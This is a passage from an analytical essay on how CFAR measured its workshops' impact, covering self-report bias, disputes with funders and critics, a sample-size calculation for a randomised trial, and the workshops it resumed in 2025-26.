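The interviews gave some idea of how CFAR had helped. Some alumni had become more willing to consider unusual options, such as leaving university early. Others could think about existential risk without feeling overwhelmed, or regularly used a particular technique to prioritize tasks. In its end-of-year newsletter, CFAR (2017) credited a "surprising amount" of its impact to internal double crux, a version of double crux for conflicts within one person's mind. Participants had used it to think about existential risk. These accounts fit Salamon's theory that better reasoning leads to better work. Other alumni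 had made friends in the community or found a job through someone they met at a workshop, which could happen at any good conference.

### Asking about "counterfactual you"

Most of each interview was about what CFAR had changed. Interviewers asked alumni to imagine a "counterfactual you" who had never come across CFAR and to say what that person would be doing now.

CFAR thought this wording reduced flattery. Yes is the friendly answer when someone asks whether CFAR made a difference to your life, but saying you would be doing valuable work without CFAR makes you look good and gives CFAR less credit. Both this wording and the interviewers' questions about other influences, which kept people from thinking only about CFAR, were improvements on asking people whether CFAR had helped.

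Even people with no temptation to flatter can misjudge how they would have done without help. McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked winners of a business plan competition how they would have done without the prize, which averaged $50,000. The competition was part of a randomised experiment, so he could check their answers. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them to stay in business and to grow, and their answers couldn't be used to identify which groups had benefited most.

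Other studies also find that people are poor judges of what a programme did for them. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compared participants' opinions of three American employment programmes with estimates from randomised experiments. In two programmes, the opinions had essentially no relationship to the estimated effects. The third showed a modest relationship, perhaps because the question was worded differently.

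In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2020), the same three economists found that participants in one of these programmes gave it more credit when they had received more intensive services, when they were doing well, and when their situation had improved since they started. CFAR's results have a similar pattern. In the survey, 35% of people with an IEI had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the other respondents. Of those with an IEI, 29% said they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, also compared with 7% of the others. More contact with CFAR may have done people more good, but successful people who had spent a lot of time around CFAR would probably have credited it either way.

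CFAR's alumni may be better judges of a program's effect on them than jobseekers or business owners are. Many had thought hard about their decisions, and a career choice can have a clear turning point, as Fallenstein's did. CFAR staff could also ask for details and reject weak stories, and they dropped five. The interviews are therefore more trustworthy than the survey, but CFAR had no control group to check either against.

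### Limits that CFAR stated and limits it did not

CFAR acknowledged many of the weaknesses, including the missing survey answers, the risk of overrating work that people had not yet done, and the danger of drawing lessons from only 22 people. It kept the profiles private because they contained personal details, and said this made its conclusions hard for outsiders to check. It also noted that the interviews would tend to miss anyone whom CFAR had drawn away from more useful work. The survey count has the same gap because it includes increases in impact but does not subtract decreases.

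CFAR also found it easier to judge its role in people's career changes than in changes in their skills. For example, it could not tell how well its September 2016 programme had helped machine learning researchers think more carefully about the effects of AI. This is a serious problem for measuring CFAR's new mission, because Salamon had argued that AI safety most needed better thinking among people already working on it, and CFAR's methods were weakest at detecting that kind of improvement.

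CFAR did not list the unreliability of self-reports among the limits. One reader raised this in a comment on the retrospective that CFAR (2017) posted on LessWrong, and thought CFAR was probably relying too much on its numbers. CFAR did mention that it might misjudge its own role, but that is a milder warning than saying people in general are bad at explaining their own lives.

CFAR also did not discuss its conflict of interest. Its own staff decided who counted, using criteria that left plenty of room for judgement, and it then used the results to raise money. It could have asked outsiders to code a sample of the answers, anonymised if necessary, or had two people code each answer separately and reported how often they agreed. Either check would have taken little work.

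Salamon's claims about the numbers were more cautious than the fundraiser's. On the EA Forum that December, she wrote that she still suspected donations to CFAR were among the best ways to reduce the "talent bottleneck" in work on AI risk. She reasoned that CFAR's benefits grew almost in proportion to the number of free programmes it could run. But she said she knew of no good way to measure or establish this, and that many people would probably disagree.

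A reader replied by asking whether the 22 profiles meant that CFAR expected to produce another 22 very high-impact alumni in the coming year, and what standard CFAR used to decide that it had affected someone. The reader also asked what CFAR's targets were for 2018 and what formula connected donations to good done. The last question was whether CFAR counted people moving into AI careers because this showed that it taught rationality well, or because moving them was its real goal.

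The published figures suggest an answer to the first question. The 22 came from 894 alumni, or about one in forty, so the 275 new participants of 2017 would yield about seven at the same rate. The question about goals is harder. A year earlier, Salamon had argued that a shortage of people was not the main thing holding back AI safety, and now she was asking for money to reduce a shortage of talent. These positions are compatible if "talent" means people who think unusually well. But an IEI records only that someone's path improved, not whether better reasoning caused the improvement.

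### The dispute over standard measures

*No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* called for CFAR to test reasoning and personality more directly, using two established measures. It predicted that both would change if workshops greatly improved how people thought. One was the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits that includes conscientiousness and neuroticism. The other was Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern.

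The author had two main objections to IEI. It relied on retrospective self-report, unlike a personality questionnaire, in which people describe themselves as they are now, or a puzzle, which tests what they can do. CFAR had also invented IEI, so nobody could use it to compare a workshop with other ways of helping people. The author had not known about the 2015 Longitudinal Study, which had used the Big Five. When they learned of it, they asked why the 2017 report left such measures out.

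Keys replied that CFAR was still collecting established measures, but that the 2017 report was about alumni's impact on the world, and an average rise in conscientiousness seemed less relevant to that. He saw these measures mainly as a sanity check that workshops did something. They were little use for improving a workshop because the results took months to arrive and were too noisy to distinguish one workshop from the next. They also couldn't show whether a particular class had worked. They were only loosely related to what CFAR cared about, so a change to the workshop that made participants more conscientious would not necessarily be one CFAR wanted.

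Keys was right that someone could become a brilliant practical problem-solver without scoring any higher on Raven's matrices. Another commenter pointed out that the test measures fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which almost no training has raised. The author answered that anxiety had affected their own scores and that CFAR might reduce it. A test of anxiety would measure that better. Since a good workshop could easily leave scores unchanged, a failure to improve would be weak evidence against CFAR.

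His case against the Big Five is weaker, because most of it concerns what CFAR's teachers need. A teacher revising a class needs quick, specific feedback, but a donor deciding whether CFAR works at all can wait a year and combine the results of many workshops, as Keys had done in 2015. The important objection for a donor is that personality traits are only loosely related to CFAR's aims. IEI was closer to those aims but much less objective. One commenter expected that CFAR would not take even a notable change in the Big Five as proof that it was on the right track, because it was not trying to measure those traits. The commenter accepted that a project might have to invent its own measures, but thought it then needed far more evidence that it was doing something useful.

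## How critics, funders and CFAR itself judged the evidence, 2018 to 2026

In January 2018, a month after CFAR published its survey and interviews, Open Philanthropy, its largest known funder, recommended a further $1,000,000 over two years (*Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*). Open Philanthropy said CFAR had largely met its milestones for running itself better. It would judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes improved people's careers, but it didn't say what would count as adequate.

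Open Philanthropy valued the workshops mainly for introducing people to effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it, which it hoped would lead talented people into more useful careers. A workshop could have done this just by introducing the right people to each other, without producing the better thinking that Salamon cared about.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year of operating costs. It didn't say why it was ending its general support, so the exit doesn't show what it thought of CFAR's evidence. In 2022 it still recommended another $700,000 to CFAR for SPARC, the summer programme for school pupils.

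### Open Philanthropy's own survey

Late in 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose careers it thought especially valuable for the long-term future, many of them in AI safety. Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who also investigated the exit grant. Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, a high rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours.

Whereas CFAR had asked its alumni what they had gone on to do, Rose and Zabel asked people already doing promising work how they had got there. Respondents first named the four things in their lives that had most increased their expected impact, with no list to choose from. They then rated 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, and picked the three that had helped them most.

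CFAR did well in Open Philanthropy's survey. Rose placed it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong, which matched or beat the top group on some measures and fell behind on others. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted ranking for the unprompted question, though fewer than 8% of respondents named it. The rankings did not account for each organisation's costs. For programmes that CFAR ran jointly with MIRI, the analysts split the credit equally, as Salamon had recommended.

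The survey also showed that question wording affected the answers. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but only 13th or 15th when they had to name influences unprompted. Rose suspected that some people who were asked whether an organisation had helped them answered whether they liked it instead. CFAR's own alumni survey had asked people directly about CFAR, so it could have had the same problem.

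Rose acknowledged that the data came mainly from success stories. Someone who lost all interest in AI safety because of a workshop would never have received an invitation. Even among people who were invited, groups and writings associated with the rationality community tended to draw more negative reactions than others.

Open Philanthropy also let CFAR use the questionnaire for its own impact evaluation, and helped survey some people CFAR wanted to know more about. It left those answers out of its report because the people surveyed didn't necessarily meet its selection criteria. Like the case studies, the published survey can't show how often a workshop improved a career.

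### Counting alumni in AI safety

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce existential risk. Its *April 2019* (2019) lists an unrestricted grant of $150,000 to CFAR. Its *August 2019* (2019) records a recommendation for a second grant of the same amount, which was not paid. The fund listed CFAR among applicants that had found other money or changed their plans.

In the application the Long-Term Future Fund considered that August, CFAR reported that its alumni made up 27% of attendees at a 2019 Future of Life Institute conference on AI. It also listed 24 graduates who had gone on to work in AI safety, 16 of them at MIRI.

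CFAR alumni could have made up 27% of the conference's attendees even if the workshops had affected no one. Suppose 400 people are already interested in AI safety, and 108 of them attend a CFAR workshop that has no effect on their careers. If a quarter of the alumni and a quarter of the others are later invited to the conference and attend, 27 of its 100 attendees will be alumni. The real conference was also a somewhat questionable source of independent evidence, since four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni.

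The list of 24 has no comparison group. Two thirds of the people on it worked at MIRI, and some of them may have been on their way there already, as Garrabrant was. The list still shows that a good number of people came into AI safety partly through CFAR.

### The argument about legibility

Oliver Habryka, who made the case for CFAR at the fund, thought its value came from recruitment, training, and the standards of reasoning it spread through the community. Only recruitment is easy to count, so he was wary of pressing CFAR too hard for legibility, meaning work that outsiders can easily understand and check.

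His example was American public education, where he thought standardised curricula and tests had made schools more alike, even though most of the value comes from exceptional results. CFAR could suffer in a similar way. If donors paid it for each alum who took an AI safety job, the easiest strategy would be to admit people who were about to take one anyway. This would raise the number of alumni taking these jobs but reduce CFAR's counterfactual impact.

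Even so, Habryka thought CFAR was doing too little to make its work easy for outsiders to understand and assess. Evidence that convinces people with different viewpoints also gives an organisation better grounds for believing in its own work. He said CFAR had told him it planned to be more open in the coming months, and that he might attach conditions to future recommendations.

Other people in the online discussion wanted him to go further. One saw no reason a four-day workshop couldn't have a careful impact evaluation. Another replied that CFAR had less to fear than a school system does from making its work legible to outsiders, because its funders largely shared its goals. This commenter said CFAR could explain what it taught, publish attendance figures and keep a list of lessons learned without turning any of them into a target. Habryka answered that CFAR had already done much of this,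 though he agreed it wasn't enough.

The critics seem to have had the stronger argument. The danger Habryka described arises when people reward an organisation for a number, and CFAR could have published far more without anyone doing that. Salamon gave a less flattering reason for CFAR's reticence in its fundraiser at the end of 2025. She recalled feeling that she had to respond to any public criticism by changing course, refuting it or preventing it from recurring, for example by "withholding information about our workings so folks can't critique our plans".

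Salamon also weakened Habryka's suggestion that people's willingness to pay for workshops was a basic check on whether CFAR offered anything real. She wrote that many effective altruists were less reluctant to pay the $3,900 fee because they saw it as a contribution to the cause. Their payments were therefore partly evidence of CFAR's reputation.

### What a randomised trial would take

One participant in the discussion proposed giving CFAR a few tens of thousands of dollars to put its techniques online in an engaging form, then running a randomised trial to see whether people learned them better at a workshop than online. Habryka was open to helping but expected written material to achieve little by itself, because he had repeatedly failed to get friends to read it. The proposer was partly persuaded, but still thought that decisions about hundreds of thousands of dollars a year should rest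 on firmer evidence.

That trial would have tested how well people learn. Testing careers is much harder, because few people enter AI safety whatever happens. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of applicants would enter the field without a workshop and 10% would with one. CFAR admits half of them at random and compares the groups a few years later. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of people needed in each group is

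[1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435,

where 0.075 is the average of the two shares. The trial needs 870 people in all, close to the 894 alumni CFAR had in June 2017 after five years of work. At 25 participants each, CFAR would have to run 18 workshops just for the group it admitted. After all that, it would expect about 44 people in AI safety from one group and 22 from the other.

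A trial of an AI-focused programme could be much smaller. If the programme raised the share entering the field from 30% to 50%, about 93 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect. Neither trial would show whether a programme helped people do the same work sooner or better, unless CFAR also recorded start dates and had someone assess the work.

Cheaper designs exist, but each tests only part of the path from a workshop to progress on alignment.

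| Design | What it would test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise who attends now and who waits, then have outsiders mark reasoning tasks without knowing who attended | Whether workshops improve thinking | The tasks may not resemble real decisions |
| Admit borderline applicants by lottery and follow everyone | Whether workshops change careers | The strongest applicants may respond differently |
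| Follow rejected applicants, without a lottery | Whether alumni careers differ from those of other people who wanted to come | CFAR chose the people it thought most promising |
| Have outside researchers rate work by alumni and similar colleagues without seeing names | Whether alumni do better alignment research | Alumni may have been better researchers before they came |

The lottery seems likely to give the most evidence for the effort. CFAR has to turn some people away whenever it has more suitable applicants than places, and choosing among the borderline cases at random would be a small burden. It had done something similar in 2012 with 32 people. Small lotteries at every workshop would have produced a larger sample over the years.

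None of these designs measures whether the world becomes safer. Raters can say which of two papers is better, but they may disagree about whether either makes the world safer, as MIRI's change of mind about its own research suggests.

The training programme MATS has relied on similar evidence. In 2024 it published an analysis based on responses from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total. Of these respondents, 78% were working on AI alignment or control. That is a far higher share than CFAR could have claimed, but MATS selects people who already want to do this work. Its figure also has the same basic weakness as CFAR's, the lack of a comparison group.

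### Harms and second thoughts

In a critical 2021 account, Jessica Taylor, one of the successes in CFAR's case studies, described having a mental health crisis in 2017 and linked it partly to the social environment around MIRI and CFAR. Her account alone can't show how common such experiences were or how far CFAR was responsible. But under its methods, CFAR would have counted her move to MIRI as a gain and had no way to subtract any harm.

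When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, it advised people with a history of mania or psychosis that it was probably best not to come to its workshops. It cited some evidence that workshops like its own, meditation retreats and even philosophy books could trigger episodes in vulnerable people.

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019 and was its curriculum director for much of that time, responded to the announcement by writing that he would strongly discourage friends and family from attending. He said this was because some staff had put other goals ahead of participants' interests, though he thought this had caused no problem for at least 95% of participants. He gave few details, and another commenter objected that readers therefore couldn't judge the charge and CFAR couldn't answer it. Still, 5% of a 25-person workshop is about one person, and a search for success stories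 would almost certainly miss that person.

Salamon's own criticisms overlap with his. She recalled being frightened about AI risk all the time, and paying most attention to participants who might do good safety work, donate or help to build the community. If staff gave the most time to the people who already looked most likely to succeed, the earlier evidence would show a strong link between contact with CFAR and later success even if the contact had no effect.

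In a retrospective on why CFAR had not got further, Salamon wrote that it had kept classes because its staff found them convincing. Teachers can find it hard to tell whether a class is useful or only persuasive, though experienced ones do notice things that surveys miss.

CFAR praised internal double crux in 2017 but dropped it from mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 pause. In a post about the new workshops, CFAR explained this decision and said that Salamon now considered the technique often harmful to people's sense of themselves. She may well be right, but CFAR published no measured outcomes to support either judgement, so an outsider has little basis for choosing between them.

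### The workshops that resumed in 2025

CFAR wrote in *november 2025 workshop pilot program* that the month's event was its first mainline workshop since 2022 and "went quite well". About two thirds of the workshop's material was familiar, including goal factoring and double crux. Much of the rest was about respecting what Salamon called "who-ness", roughly a person's pride, spark and sense of being the author of their own life.

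The purpose had changed more than the timetable. Salamon wrote that CFAR was no longer working backwards from AI outcomes or trying to recruit people into AI safety. She said most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 had come from people worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She now discouraged gifts from effective altruists looking for a charity that others had already verified as efficient. If the new workshops couldn't cover their costs on these terms, she planned to close CFAR rather than return to the old ones.

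A count of AI safety careers would therefore be an unfair test of the new programme. Salamon wanted participants to judge the techniques by results they could see in the near and medium term. This protects people from making large sacrifices because of a distant promise about AI, but it gives outsiders less evidence, because participants' judgements are still retrospective self-reports, with all the problems those had in 2017.

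The evidence from November consists mostly of exit surveys and staff impressions. The most popular activity was Questing, in which participants took turns working on a problem they chose while a partner helped. Staff also found the atmosphere friendlier than at the old workshops. This mattered to Salamon, who had hesitated to restart the workshops until she knew their atmosphere could change. Exit surveys can reasonably show whether people felt rushed or pressured, but they come too early to detect changes in how people live or work.

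In September 2025 Salamon named what data to collect as one of CFAR's unsolved puzzles and asked readers for suggestions. In December she wrote that most of CFAR's material had not been verified by randomised trials, and that CFAR also believed in acting on intuition. When a reader asked why CFAR didn't try other approaches, such as weekly courses or "clearly measurable experiments", the reply defended the length of the workshops and the value of learning in a group, but didn't address the experiments.

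CFAR held a second workshop in Texas in January 2026. In June, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene advertised another for the autumn in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. On 3 December, Davis_Kingsley and pregreene (2026) announced one for March 2027 in a post with the same title. The December post describes the classes and the format but gives no results from earlier workshops.
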